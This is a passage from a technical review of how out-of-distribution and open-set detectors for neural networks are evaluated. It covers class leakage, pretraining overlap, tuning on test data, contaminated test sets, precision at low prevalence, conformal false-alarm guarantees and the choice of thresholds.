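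Evidential networks, which output a distribution over label probabilities in a single pass, were among the worst methods in *probly*'s OOD tests. *probly* presents this as further evidence that such networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. But in Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison, two evidential methods were considerably better than the rest at predicting whether a label was correct. The OOD result is therefore a good reason not to rely on evidential networks for detecting new classes, but a much weaker reason to discard them for finding mistakes on known ones.

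## Whether held-out data were really unseen

Every argument about which classes to hold out depends on those classes being new to the network. If they are not, the test still produces an AUROC, so the problem can go unnoticed. It can make a detector look better than it is or make a good detector look useless.

### A trained class labelled as unknown

The most basic mistake is to test on a class that the network trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake in a test on Tobacco, a collection of documents sorted into types such as memo, form and résumé. The test treated memos as the unknown class, but the network had trained on them. The detector switches off parts of the network in 25 different patterns, records how the network's representation of a document changes, and measures how unusual these changes are compared with those for the training documents.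 Its AUROC on this test was 0.326, far worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores.

Balachandran also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of memos and known documents, like the oracle of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz. The classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 in all five runs, so the information needed to recognise memos was available. However, the detector tended to rank memos as more normal than known documents.

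The network had trained on memos, which explains both results. It had learned features that distinguish memos from other documents in order to label them correctly, so the classifier scored perfectly. The training documents that defined "normal" for the detector also included memos, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error.

Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and trained new networks. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors and the supervised classifier, averaged over five runs.

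| Training data | Detector under test | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Supervised classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With memos | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Without memos | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

An AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove such a leak. Ascárate and colleagues often got values below 0.5 for classes that really were held out. The supervised classifier helps distinguish a leak from a new class that closely resembles the known ones, because such a class is usually hard to separate even with labels. When Balachandran held out a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and even the supervised classifier reached only 0.88.

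Balachandran turned this into a rule that flags a possible leak if the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best detector scores below 0.65. On networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. Both missed leaks involved cats, which the detectors scored as somewhat unusual even after the networks had been trained on them. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard even without a leak.

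A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the data that define "normal" and leave the network unchanged. In the 20 leaked tests, the best detector's AUROC was 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and 0.81 to 1.00 without it. This increase is evidence of the leak, but the higher values don't measure how well the detector would find a new class, because the network still has features it learned from the suspect class. A valid score requires retraining the network without that class.

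Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of training and OOD datasets and found no leak. This is reassuring for tests with unrelated datasets, where a leak is hard to introduce by mistake, but it is little evidence about class splits within one dataset.

A small programming error can have the same effect. Lu and Yan found one in UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs. Its loading code assigns 0 to the first label in a training file and 1 to the other, and the detector trains on the graphs labelled 1. In two toxicity datasets the first molecule is inactive, so the detector trains on active molecules, which the test treats as anomalies.

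### Pretraining that covers the held-out classes

Pretraining can also expose a network to the held-out classes. Many image classifiers start from weights pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories. Researchers then fine-tune the network on the known classes. They may exclude the held-out classes from this step even though the pretraining data included thousands of examples of them.

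In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a vision transformer did not fit their trend linking accuracy to detection. They pointed out that it had benefited from pretraining on categories from the "unseen" sets. For birds, cars and aircraft, they avoided the usual ImageNet pretraining because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. They instead pretrained without labels on Places, a collection of scene photographs. These photographs can still show cars or birds, but they provide much less information about particular models and species.

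Pretraining can change results a lot. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The transformer's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution was 96%, against 85% for the best earlier method. A transformer pretrained without labels also beat the earlier method by a wide margin, so a network can benefit from pretraining images without being taught their classes.

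Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, argue that such a test is still an open-set test. They pretrained a network on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 60 CIFAR-100 classes and used its features to train a separate classifier. They concede that the network had already seen all the CIFAR-100 classes, but give three reasons why this is acceptable:

- ImageNet pictures have a very different resolution from CIFAR-100 pictures.
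- Fine-tuning makes a network forget some of what it learned earlier.
- The final classifier never sees ImageNet.

The last reason is weak, because the final classifier uses features that the network learned partly from ImageNet. Li and colleagues' network could barely detect dogs because its training had never required it to tell them from cats. Pretraining on both animals would reward learning that difference, and a detector could then use the difference without being trained on dogs. The argument about forgetting is stronger, but the gain from 85% to 96% shows that fine-tuned networks can keep much of the useful information from pretraining.

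It is less clear that the gain comes from having seen the held-out classes. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tested this on Office31, a collection of pictures of office objects, by comparing a network pretrained on all of ImageNet with one pretrained on ImageNet without the categories that matched the unseen classes. For an unseen class of desk chairs, for example, the second network's training set excluded desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. The results differed only slightly, and the smaller training set could have caused that difference. The task was somewhat different, however, because the system also had to sort the unseen images into new classes.

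Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, reached a similar conclusion for detection. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped many detectors, but the benefit was not noticeably larger for the OOD classes that ImageNet-21K covers. One of their examples supports the argument about forgetting. A vision transformer trained to label ImageNet-21K categories recognised 92% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. But a pretrained transformer used as a classifier for the standard 1,000 classes, with the Mahalanobis distance as its score, accepted 98% of the fur seals as known, often confusing them with sea lions.

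Broad pretraining thus seems to help mainly by producing better features, not by exposing the network to particular classes. Even so, if one method starts from a pretrained network and another from random weights, the difference between their scores reflects the pretraining as well as the method.

It is harder to tell whether held-out classes were really unseen when a model was pretrained on web data, because nobody can easily list the classes it has seen. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and Das (2025) ran an open-set test on CIFAR-10 with three frozen pretrained networks, and CLIP separated known from unknown classes best. But CIFAR-10's classes are common things like frogs and trucks, which CLIP must have seen many times in training. The test therefore compares how useful the three networks' features are for common objects, and can't show how CLIP would respond to something absent from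 its training data.

Researchers sometimes answer this concern by counting how many benchmark images also appear in the training data. *Delving into Spectral Clustering with Vision-Language Representations* (2026) used a version of CLIP whose training data overlap with only 0.02% of CIFAR-10 and 1.02% of the standard ImageNet dataset. This version grouped images as well as or better than OpenAI's, so the paper concludes that copied images don't explain its results. That is reasonable evidence about memorised images, but a held-out-class test requires unseen classes, and a model trained without CIFAR-10's frog images may still have been trained on many other images of frogs.

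Test images can also leak into the training data. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), a model similar to CLIP was about 14 points more accurate on one group of leaked ImageNet images than on images that had not leaked. If test images from the known classes have leaked and those from the held-out classes haven't, the model may be more confident about the known classes for this reason alone, which would raise the AUROC.

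Whether pretraining overlap matters also depends on how people will use the classifier. If a shop's product classifier will use CLIP, a test with CLIP is the right one, and most new products will probably resemble things on the web. The same test would be misleading for a classifier of rare tumours, because the tumours it will fail to recognise are probably rare in the pretraining data too.

### Tuning the detector on the test novelty

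Every time researchers use test results to choose a threshold, a setting or a training stage, they adapt the detector a little to the held-out classes, even if the network was never trained on them.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much this can matter. Researchers usually trained a detector to separate a source dataset from an outlier dataset, then tested it on new images from the same two datasets. Shafaei and colleagues instead took the known images from the source dataset, used a second dataset to choose the threshold and settings, and took the test outliers from a third. They repeated this for 308 combinations of datasets.

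An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish a source dataset from an outlier dataset was almost perfect when tested on those two datasets. When the outliers came from a third dataset, its accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors with more adjustable parameters tended to lose more accuracy. ODIN, the best method, averaged less than 80%.

Researchers can do the same with classes instead of datasets, and Kirchheim and colleagues' scheme allows this. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) does it on ImageNet, with separate "negative" classes for training and validation. The negative classes should not be too similar to the unknown test classes. If a researcher tunes a detector on beagles and tests it on foxhounds, the threshold may suit hounds better than other new classes. Koch and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting CIFAR-100 by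 its 20 superclasses, such as groups of related animals, instead of by its 100 individual classes.

They also tested methods that train on examples of unknown classes, scoring each method once on a test that included those same classes and once on a test with only new unknown classes. This training improved the first score by up to 30%, but generally improved the second much less.

Choosing when to stop training is a less obvious form of tuning. A network's ability to detect anomalies goes up and down during training, so researchers save several versions, called checkpoints, and pick one. Lu and Yan audited the code for the UB-GOLD benchmark and found that it keeps the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set. The UB-GOLD paper disclosed that other settings were tuned on the test data, but not that checkpoints were chosen this way. Of the 14 other code bases in the audit, eight used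 test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. The audit doesn't show that the published numbers came from the audited code.

Choosing the checkpoint this way raised AUROC for UB-GOLD's 12 detectors by an average of 5.1 points over the final checkpoint (95% interval 4.0 to 6.2). When the anomalies came from a different dataset, the gain was 9.8 points. Many papers report smaller differences than this between a new method and the previous best.

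Part of the gain comes from checkpoints that are better at detecting the anomalies in the test, and part comes from checkpoints that score well on the particular test graphs by chance. The best of several random class splits overstates a method's typical score in a similar way.

Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured its performance on the other half. The gain was 2.9 points, compared with 6.5 when the checkpoint was chosen and measured on the same graphs, so the other 3.6 points came from using the same graphs for both.

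The second part, which comes from luck, should be smaller in large image tests. With 6,000 known and 4,000 held-out images, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of only about 0.005. The first part doesn't shrink as the test grows, because it reflects a real ability to detect those particular anomalies. But a developer without labelled anomalies could not have picked that checkpoint.

### Known objects in "unknown" images

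An image labelled as unknown in the test may contain an object from a known class, in which case the network is right to accept it. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes in 400 random images from each of the most common OOD datasets for ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of images in which they found one.

| "Unknown" test set | Images showing a known object |
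| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from overlap between the lists of known and unknown classes. "Rainbow lorikeet" was an unknown class although "lorikeet" is a known one, and Places had hayfields although "hay" is known. Comparing names doesn't catch every overlap. ImageNet's police dogs are mostly German shepherds, but the hierarchy doesn't place either class under the other. Other errors come from individual pictures that contain a known class. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras.

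These images raise the measured miss rate. Let c be the share of test images that show a known object, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and m the true miss rate on the rest. The measured rate is then

$$\text{measured miss rate} = c\,a + (1-c)\,m$$

A perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with known objects and rejects all others would have a measured miss rate of about 40% (0.416 × 0.95) on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 54% on Species.

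AUROC has a similar limit. If held-out images that contain known objects received the same scores as ordinary known images, a detector that was perfect on the rest would reach only 79% on the hard classes and 73% on the easy ones. Vaze and colleagues measured 78.7% on the easy classes, which exceeds this limit, so these images must on average receive higher uncertainty scores than ordinary known ones. This is plausible because the known object is often small or in the background. The easy set contains more of these images than the hard set, so removing them from both might widen the gap between the two AUROC scores.

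Contamination can also reverse a comparison by penalising the better detector more. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture as a squirrel monkey with low confidence and got credit for detecting an unknown image. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's miss rate fell by about 26 points with the maximum softmax probability and 33 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

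NINCO, a replacement test set, has 5,879 images from 64 classes. Its creators checked every image themselves and removed unclear cases and any image in which a known object was even partly visible. They argue that automatic filtering would not have been enough, because a program that could find all the known objects would already have solved the problem the test is meant to pose.

Other papers have followed. *COSTARR* (2025) moved its results for the contaminated ImageNet splits to a supplement. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists both NINCO and the larger ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

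This cleaning rule does not suit every use. Someone who photographs the flying fox wants to know what the animal is, so "orange" is a wrong answer even though the picture contains oranges. A test made only of clean images leaves out such cases. Researchers could report them separately instead of counting them as right or wrong.

Class splits of CIFAR-10 should be less affected, because its small pictures usually show one object. A split of ImageNet that holds out computer mice but keeps keyboards as a known class could be badly affected, because photos of keyboards often show a mouse too.

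### Holding out the wrong unit

The test images may be new while their source is familiar. This matters if the system will face new sources in use.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, such as attempts to bypass safety rules. The classifiers take a language model's internal activations as input and are trained on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, a random fifth of the prompts serves as the test set, so the training and test sets both include prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with holding out each dataset in turn for testing and training on the rest.

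The AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. One reason is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on datasets with a real mixture of both kinds.

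Fomin's classifiers learn from labelled examples of both groups, so this is not a held-out-class test. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, found a similar problem in a test that does hold out classes. They tested detectors on tables where each row has an entity, such as a seller in an online marketplace, and a class, such as a product category. A detector should flag a product from an unknown category, but not shoes from a new seller if shoes are a known category.

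With a random split, the known-class test rows come from entities, such as sellers, that also appear in the training data. Wu and colleagues compared these rows with known-class test rows from new entities, keeping the unknown-class rows the same. On six tasks, using familiar entities raised the AUROC of all eight detectors by 5.2 to 15.8 points and changed the detectors' ranking.

The inflation arises because rows from familiar entities are unusually easy to accept. In a gesture dataset, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.76 for the unknown class, and 0.51 for known classes from new entities. A confidence threshold would have separated the unknown class from the familiar rows fairly well, but it would have flagged many known-class rows from new entities before it flagged the unknown class.

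Image networks may be less sensitive to this. Wu and colleagues' detectors use models that compare each row with a table of labelled examples instead of learning from them in advance. With the maximum softmax probability, new entities lowered these models' AUROC by 8.5 to 9.2 points, compared with 5.1 and 2.1 points for two conventionally trained models. But image data often have the same structure, since several scans can come from one patient and thousands of wildlife photographs from one fixed camera. If a random split puts some of a camera's photographs in the training set and others in the test set, a detector will accept the known test images more easily than photographs from a new camera.

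Testing on data from familiar sources is sometimes appropriate. A phone that recognises its owner's gestures will mostly be used by that person, so testing on that person is realistic. But a hospital that wants to use a classifier on future patients needs a test with new patients, in both the known and the held-out classes.

### Checks before trusting a result

A researcher can look for each of these failures with a separate check:

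| Possible failure | Check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network trained on the "unknown" class | List the labels in the data used to train the network and to fit the detector. If only the results are available, refit the detector without the suspect class. | A held-out label is on the list, or AUROC jumps after refitting |
| Pretraining covered the held-out classes | Search the pretraining labels or captions for the held-out classes, and repeat the test with a network pretrained without them. | The score or the ranking of methods changes |
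| Tuning used the test novelty | Record which images determined each threshold, setting and checkpoint. Repeat the test with the final checkpoint, or tune on other unknown classes. | The score falls |
| "Unknown" images show known objects | Inspect a random sample of held-out images. | Known objects are visible in more than a few |
| Training and test share sources | Count the people, cameras or datasets that appear in both. Repeat the test with whole sources left out. | The score falls |

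Comparing class names is a good start, but different datasets can use different names for the same thing. *dinov3.seg* (2026), a system that labels every part of an image, compares classes by appearance instead. It averages the features of each class's images and counts a test class as seen if its average has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a training class. By this measure, all 20 classes of one of its test datasets had already appeared in training. The method can produce false alarms, because a fish crow may be that similar to an American crow without being the same species, so it is best used to find pairs for a person to check.

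Inspecting a random sample of the held-out images avoids the bias of inspecting only those the detector accepted, which are the apparent misses. Removing images of known objects from that group alone lowers the miss rate unfairly, because contaminated images that the detector flagged still count as successes. With a random sample of 400 images, the estimated share of contaminated ones has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

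It is hardest to rule out that a network saw the held-out classes while pretraining on web data, because the data may be secret and training a second model without those classes is usually too expensive. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding out things that did not exist when the pretraining data were collected, such as new car models. Otherwise, a paper should say that the held-out classes were not used to train the classifier but may have appeared in the pretraining data.

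## What a false-positive rate says about reliability

Suppose a held-out-class test passes all these checks, and the network accepts 40% of held-out images when it flags 5% of known ones. A user can't tell from these rates alone how often a flag will be right or how many images of new classes the network will accept, because both also depend on how common new classes are in use and whether they resemble the few classes in the test.

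### Flags when new classes are rare

In a CIFAR-10 test with six known classes, 40% of the test images come from held-out classes. New classes may be far rarer in use. If 0.1% of a million inputs are from new classes, a 5% false-positive rate on the 999,000 known inputs produces 49,950 false alarms. A system that detects 60% of the 1,000 new inputs catches 600 and misses 400, so only about 1.2% of its 50,550 flags are correct.

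In general, if π is the share of new inputs, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

This share is the precision. The table keeps the error rates at 5% and 40% and varies only π.

| Share of inputs that are new | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 57.1% |
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

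The formula is exact, but using it this way assumes that both error rates stay the same outside the test.

When 0.1% of inputs are new, 99.9% are known even without a detector. Among the inputs the detector accepts, that share rises only to 99.96%. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 60% of new inputs, the detector would need a false-positive rate of 0.06%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how poorly precision can transfer between pools of data. One detector had a precision of 100% on a pool where every item was actually positive, and 91% on a pool where 82% were. A user might expect about 95% on a third pool, but only 10.5% of its items were positive, and the measured precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% given that pool's share of positives.

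The share of positives can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, one of the single detectors has a precision of 56.5%, while an ensemble of detectors has 12.8%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times higher. The paper notes that this reverses the practical conclusion of its earlier comparison.

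AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, so it does not reveal this problem. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare. But AUPR depends on the mix in the test set, so a test with 40% held-out images will still give a misleadingly high value. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) deals with this by reporting average precision separately for each share of OOD inputs.

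### Four thousand images but only four classes

A 40% miss rate measured on 4,000 images has a 95% binomial interval of about ±1.5 percentage points. This interval assumes that the images are independent, and it applies to further images of the same held-out classes in the same proportions, not to other new classes.

Suppose that the 4,000 images come from four classes with miss rates of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. The standard deviation of these rates is 31.6 points, so their average has a standard error of 15.8 points. With only four classes, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, or about ±50 points. This treats the four classes as a random sample of the new classes the network will meet, and their miss rates as roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is crude for rates that cannot fall below zero, but four such classes clearly give only a very rough estimate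 of the average for new classes.

The 4,000 images estimate that average about as precisely as ten images, each from a different random class. More images of the same four classes would hardly improve the estimate. A researcher would need about 40 classes to narrow the interval to ±10 points.

The risk from the next new class can also be bounded without assuming a normal distribution. If that class is exchangeable with the four tested classes, meaning that all orderings of the five are equally likely, it has at most a 20% chance of being the hardest, and so up to a 20% chance of a miss rate above 80%. With 19 tested classes, the chance that the next one is the hardest falls to at most 5%.

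The plain average also treats the four classes as equally common. If 70% of new inputs came from the hardest class and 10% from each of the others, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

Even if no class in a test fails, other classes could. Suppose a researcher counts a class as a failure if the network misses more than half of its images, and none of 20 randomly drawn classes fails. If a share $q$ of all classes would fail, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{20}$, which is 5% when $q$ is 14%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of classes would fail. This bound holds only if the researcher defines failure in advance, draws the classes independently, and has enough images of each class to tell whether it fails. The bound applies to the share of classes, not of inputs, so a single failing class could still supply most of the new inputs.

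To lower the bound to 1%, a researcher would need 299 classes without a failure. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) doubts that test sets can establish an OOD detector's accuracy precisely enough for safety-critical uses, where acceptable error rates are extremely low. These numbers support that doubt, at least for tests with only a few held-out classes.

The assumption that OOD inputs are drawn at random is the hardest to defend. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that in many applications no fixed probability distribution can describe future OOD inputs. They recommend showing how results vary across OOD classes and publishing the result for each class, so that readers can focus on the classes that matter to them.

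### What known data can guarantee

A developer can bound the false-alarm rate without knowing anything about new classes. The method uses conformal p-values, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse in detail. After training the network, the developer computes uncertainty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for n calibration images. These come from the known classes but played no part in training. A later input x with score s(x) gets the p-value

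$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The system flags x if p(x) is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, it flags an input if at most 49 calibration images have an equal or higher score. The input must therefore rank among the 50 most uncertain of 1,000. A known image exchangeable with the calibration images has at most a 5% chance of ranking that high. This holds for any network and any uncertainty score, even a random one, so the guarantee does not mean that the detector is good.

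The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. For continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate with a given set follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

The actual false-positive rate varies with the images used for calibration. With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. With 100 images and a target of 10%, there is a 5.5% chance that the actual rate exceeds 15%. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 images and a target of 1%, there is a real possibility that it exceeds 1.5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) reports that false-positive rates across 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each varied almost exactly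 as predicted.

Bates and colleagues also derive a stronger bound that holds, with a chosen probability, for every threshold at once, so a developer can pick the threshold after looking at the scores. If a threshold flags about 2.5% of 1,000 calibration images, its actual false-alarm rate is at most 3.8%, with 90% confidence. For detectors that combine several tests, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also bounds the false-alarm probability for a particular calibration set.

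Novello and colleagues applied such a correction to published detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark. To be 99% sure of not underestimating the false-alarm rates, they had to lower AUROC by roughly one to two points. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, AUROC fell from 87.7% to 86.6%. The correction accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of known images, not for the choice of OOD data, which can matter much more.

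Conformal p-values can also address the problem of rare new classes. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to these p-values, can keep the expected share of flags that are false at or below a chosen level α. For a batch of m inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. For it to flag 600 of a million inputs at α = 10%, all 600 p-values must be at most 0.00006. That requires at least 16,666 calibration images, and with exactly that many, all 600 inputs must score higher than every calibration image. A weaker detector might flag nothing, which would still satisfy the guarantee.

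All these guarantees fail if known inputs change after calibration. A new camera or a new mix of known classes can raise their uncertainty scores. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that a single threshold gives different false-alarm rates for different known classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix. Among the million inputs, an increase of one percentage point in the overall rate would add 9,990 false alarms, many more than the 600 catches.

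In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a threshold that accepted 99% of all known scores from tissue images rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known anomalies. For example, if 95% of the tissue is healthy, a threshold could reject 0.2% of it and 16% of the known anomalies and still accept 99% overall. If known anomalies later made up 20% of the tissue, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.4%. The paper instead uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, which requires enough calibration data for every class.

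### Why no similar guarantee covers new classes

The same argument cannot bound the miss rate, because a developer has no calibration images from future new classes. Unless a detector flags every input, it will completely miss a new class whose images all fall among the inputs it accepts.

Two theoretical papers examine which assumptions would help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on known data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error with enough data, for every combination of known and new distributions under consideration. The paper proves that this is impossible if all combinations are allowed, except in trivial cases.

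When known and new classes overlap, so that an image could equally well show either, the system should accept the image if new classes are rare and flag it if they are common. Training data from known classes contain no information about how common new classes are. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common new inputs are. For AUROC, the best ranking depends on where the new inputs overlap with the known ones.

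Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, OOD detection can be unlearnable for sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. For fully connected networks, they prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the condition offers little practical assurance. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

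Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They also consider a weaker kind of learnability, in which the amount of data needed can differ from case to case without a common limit. Even this is impossible if the only assumption is that known and new data do not overlap. It becomes possible if every new input is more than a fixed distance τ from all the known data. The system can then accept an input if it lies within τ of some training example and flag it otherwise. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms decline as the training examples cover more of the region of known data.

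Assuming that the data have sufficiently smooth probability densities also helps. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like these. But a user would have to show that future new classes have them too. In Li and colleagues' network, the features of held-out dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, so there was no gap for a distance rule to use.

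Some methods do give guarantees for OOD inputs, but narrower ones. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives an upper bound on a network's confidence for all slightly altered versions of a given OOD image, so an attacker can't push the confidence above the bound by changing each pixel a little. The bound doesn't cover a different picture of the same object, let alone a picture of another class.

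*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) bounds both false alarms and misses, but it defines a shift by its effect on the task. The detector tests whether a robot's expected cost is higher in a batch of new environments than in training. In one test with a shift that did not affect the task, the maximum softmax probability flagged every batch, while the paper's method flagged 0.1%. The method requires observing the cost of the robot's actions in the new environments, and an image classifier usually gets no such feedback before it must flag or accept a picture.

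### One threshold for everything

In a benchmark, researchers can choose a different threshold for each OOD dataset, but a user has to choose one for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, measured the difference this makes. The table shows results for the detector ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network.

| How the threshold is chosen | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, TinyImageNet | Miss rate, house numbers |
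| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal error rates on TinyImageNet | 4.7% | 4.7% | – |
| Equal error rates on house numbers | 18.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Accept 95% of known images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

No single threshold gives the results in both of the top two rows. If a user sets the threshold to accept 95% of known images, the detector misses about half of the house numbers. If the user tunes the threshold on CIFAR-100 instead, the detector misses 17% of the house numbers but flags almost one in five known images.

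A threshold chosen using the test set makes the result look better than it should, because it relies on information about the unknown images that a developer would not have. The two definitions of FPR95 differ in this respect. A developer needs only known images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them, but would need a representative sample of unknown images to set one that flags 95% of those.

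Even a threshold set on known images gives a slightly optimistic false-alarm rate if the rate is measured on the same images, because it is then 5% by construction. The true rate has a standard error of only 0.3 points with 6,000 images, but 2.2 points with 100. Setting the threshold on separate calibration images avoids the problem.

The 95% itself is a convention. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that some papers use 80% instead, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which concerns arc welding, describes the usual choice as arbitrary. Paplhám and colleagues describe two ways to choose a threshold for a purpose. One can limit the false-alarm rate to what the user can handle and catch as many new inputs as possible, or minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. For costs in use, the weights must include how common new inputs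 are:

$$\text{cost per input} = (1-\pi)\,a\,c_{\text{false alarm}} + \pi\,m\,c_{\text{miss}}$$

The table applies this to the million inputs with 0.1% from new classes. The error rates are invented, each false alarm carries a penalty of 1, and catching an input from a new class carries no penalty.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
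| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (no detector) | 100% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 80,999 | 800,999 |
| 1% | 60% | 69,990 | 609,990 |
| 5% | 40% | 89,950 | 449,950 |
| 20% | 15% | 214,800 | 349,800 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of these thresholds flags 1% of known inputs, not the conventional 5%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best one flags 20%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system can do after it flags an input. A photo app can ask an expert, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception system until the images look familiar again.

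The expected share of OOD inputs also matters when a detector outputs a probability. Meinke and colleagues train part of their detector as if known and OOD inputs were equally common, and show how to adjust it for other shares. Suppose such a detector gives an input a 90% probability of being OOD, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.1% of inputs are OOD, the adjustment divides those odds by 999, which lowers the probability to 0.9%.

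### A metric that includes the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores of known and unknown inputs are. Two detectors can have a perfect AUROC even though one leaves a wide gap between the two groups and the other almost none. A small error in the threshold would matter much more for the second detector. The researchers propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, it is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. Lower values are better.

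The areas have a simple meaning. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of known inputs, $\bar{s}_{\text{known}}$, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of new inputs, $\bar{s}_{\text{new}}$. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{known}})}{2}$$

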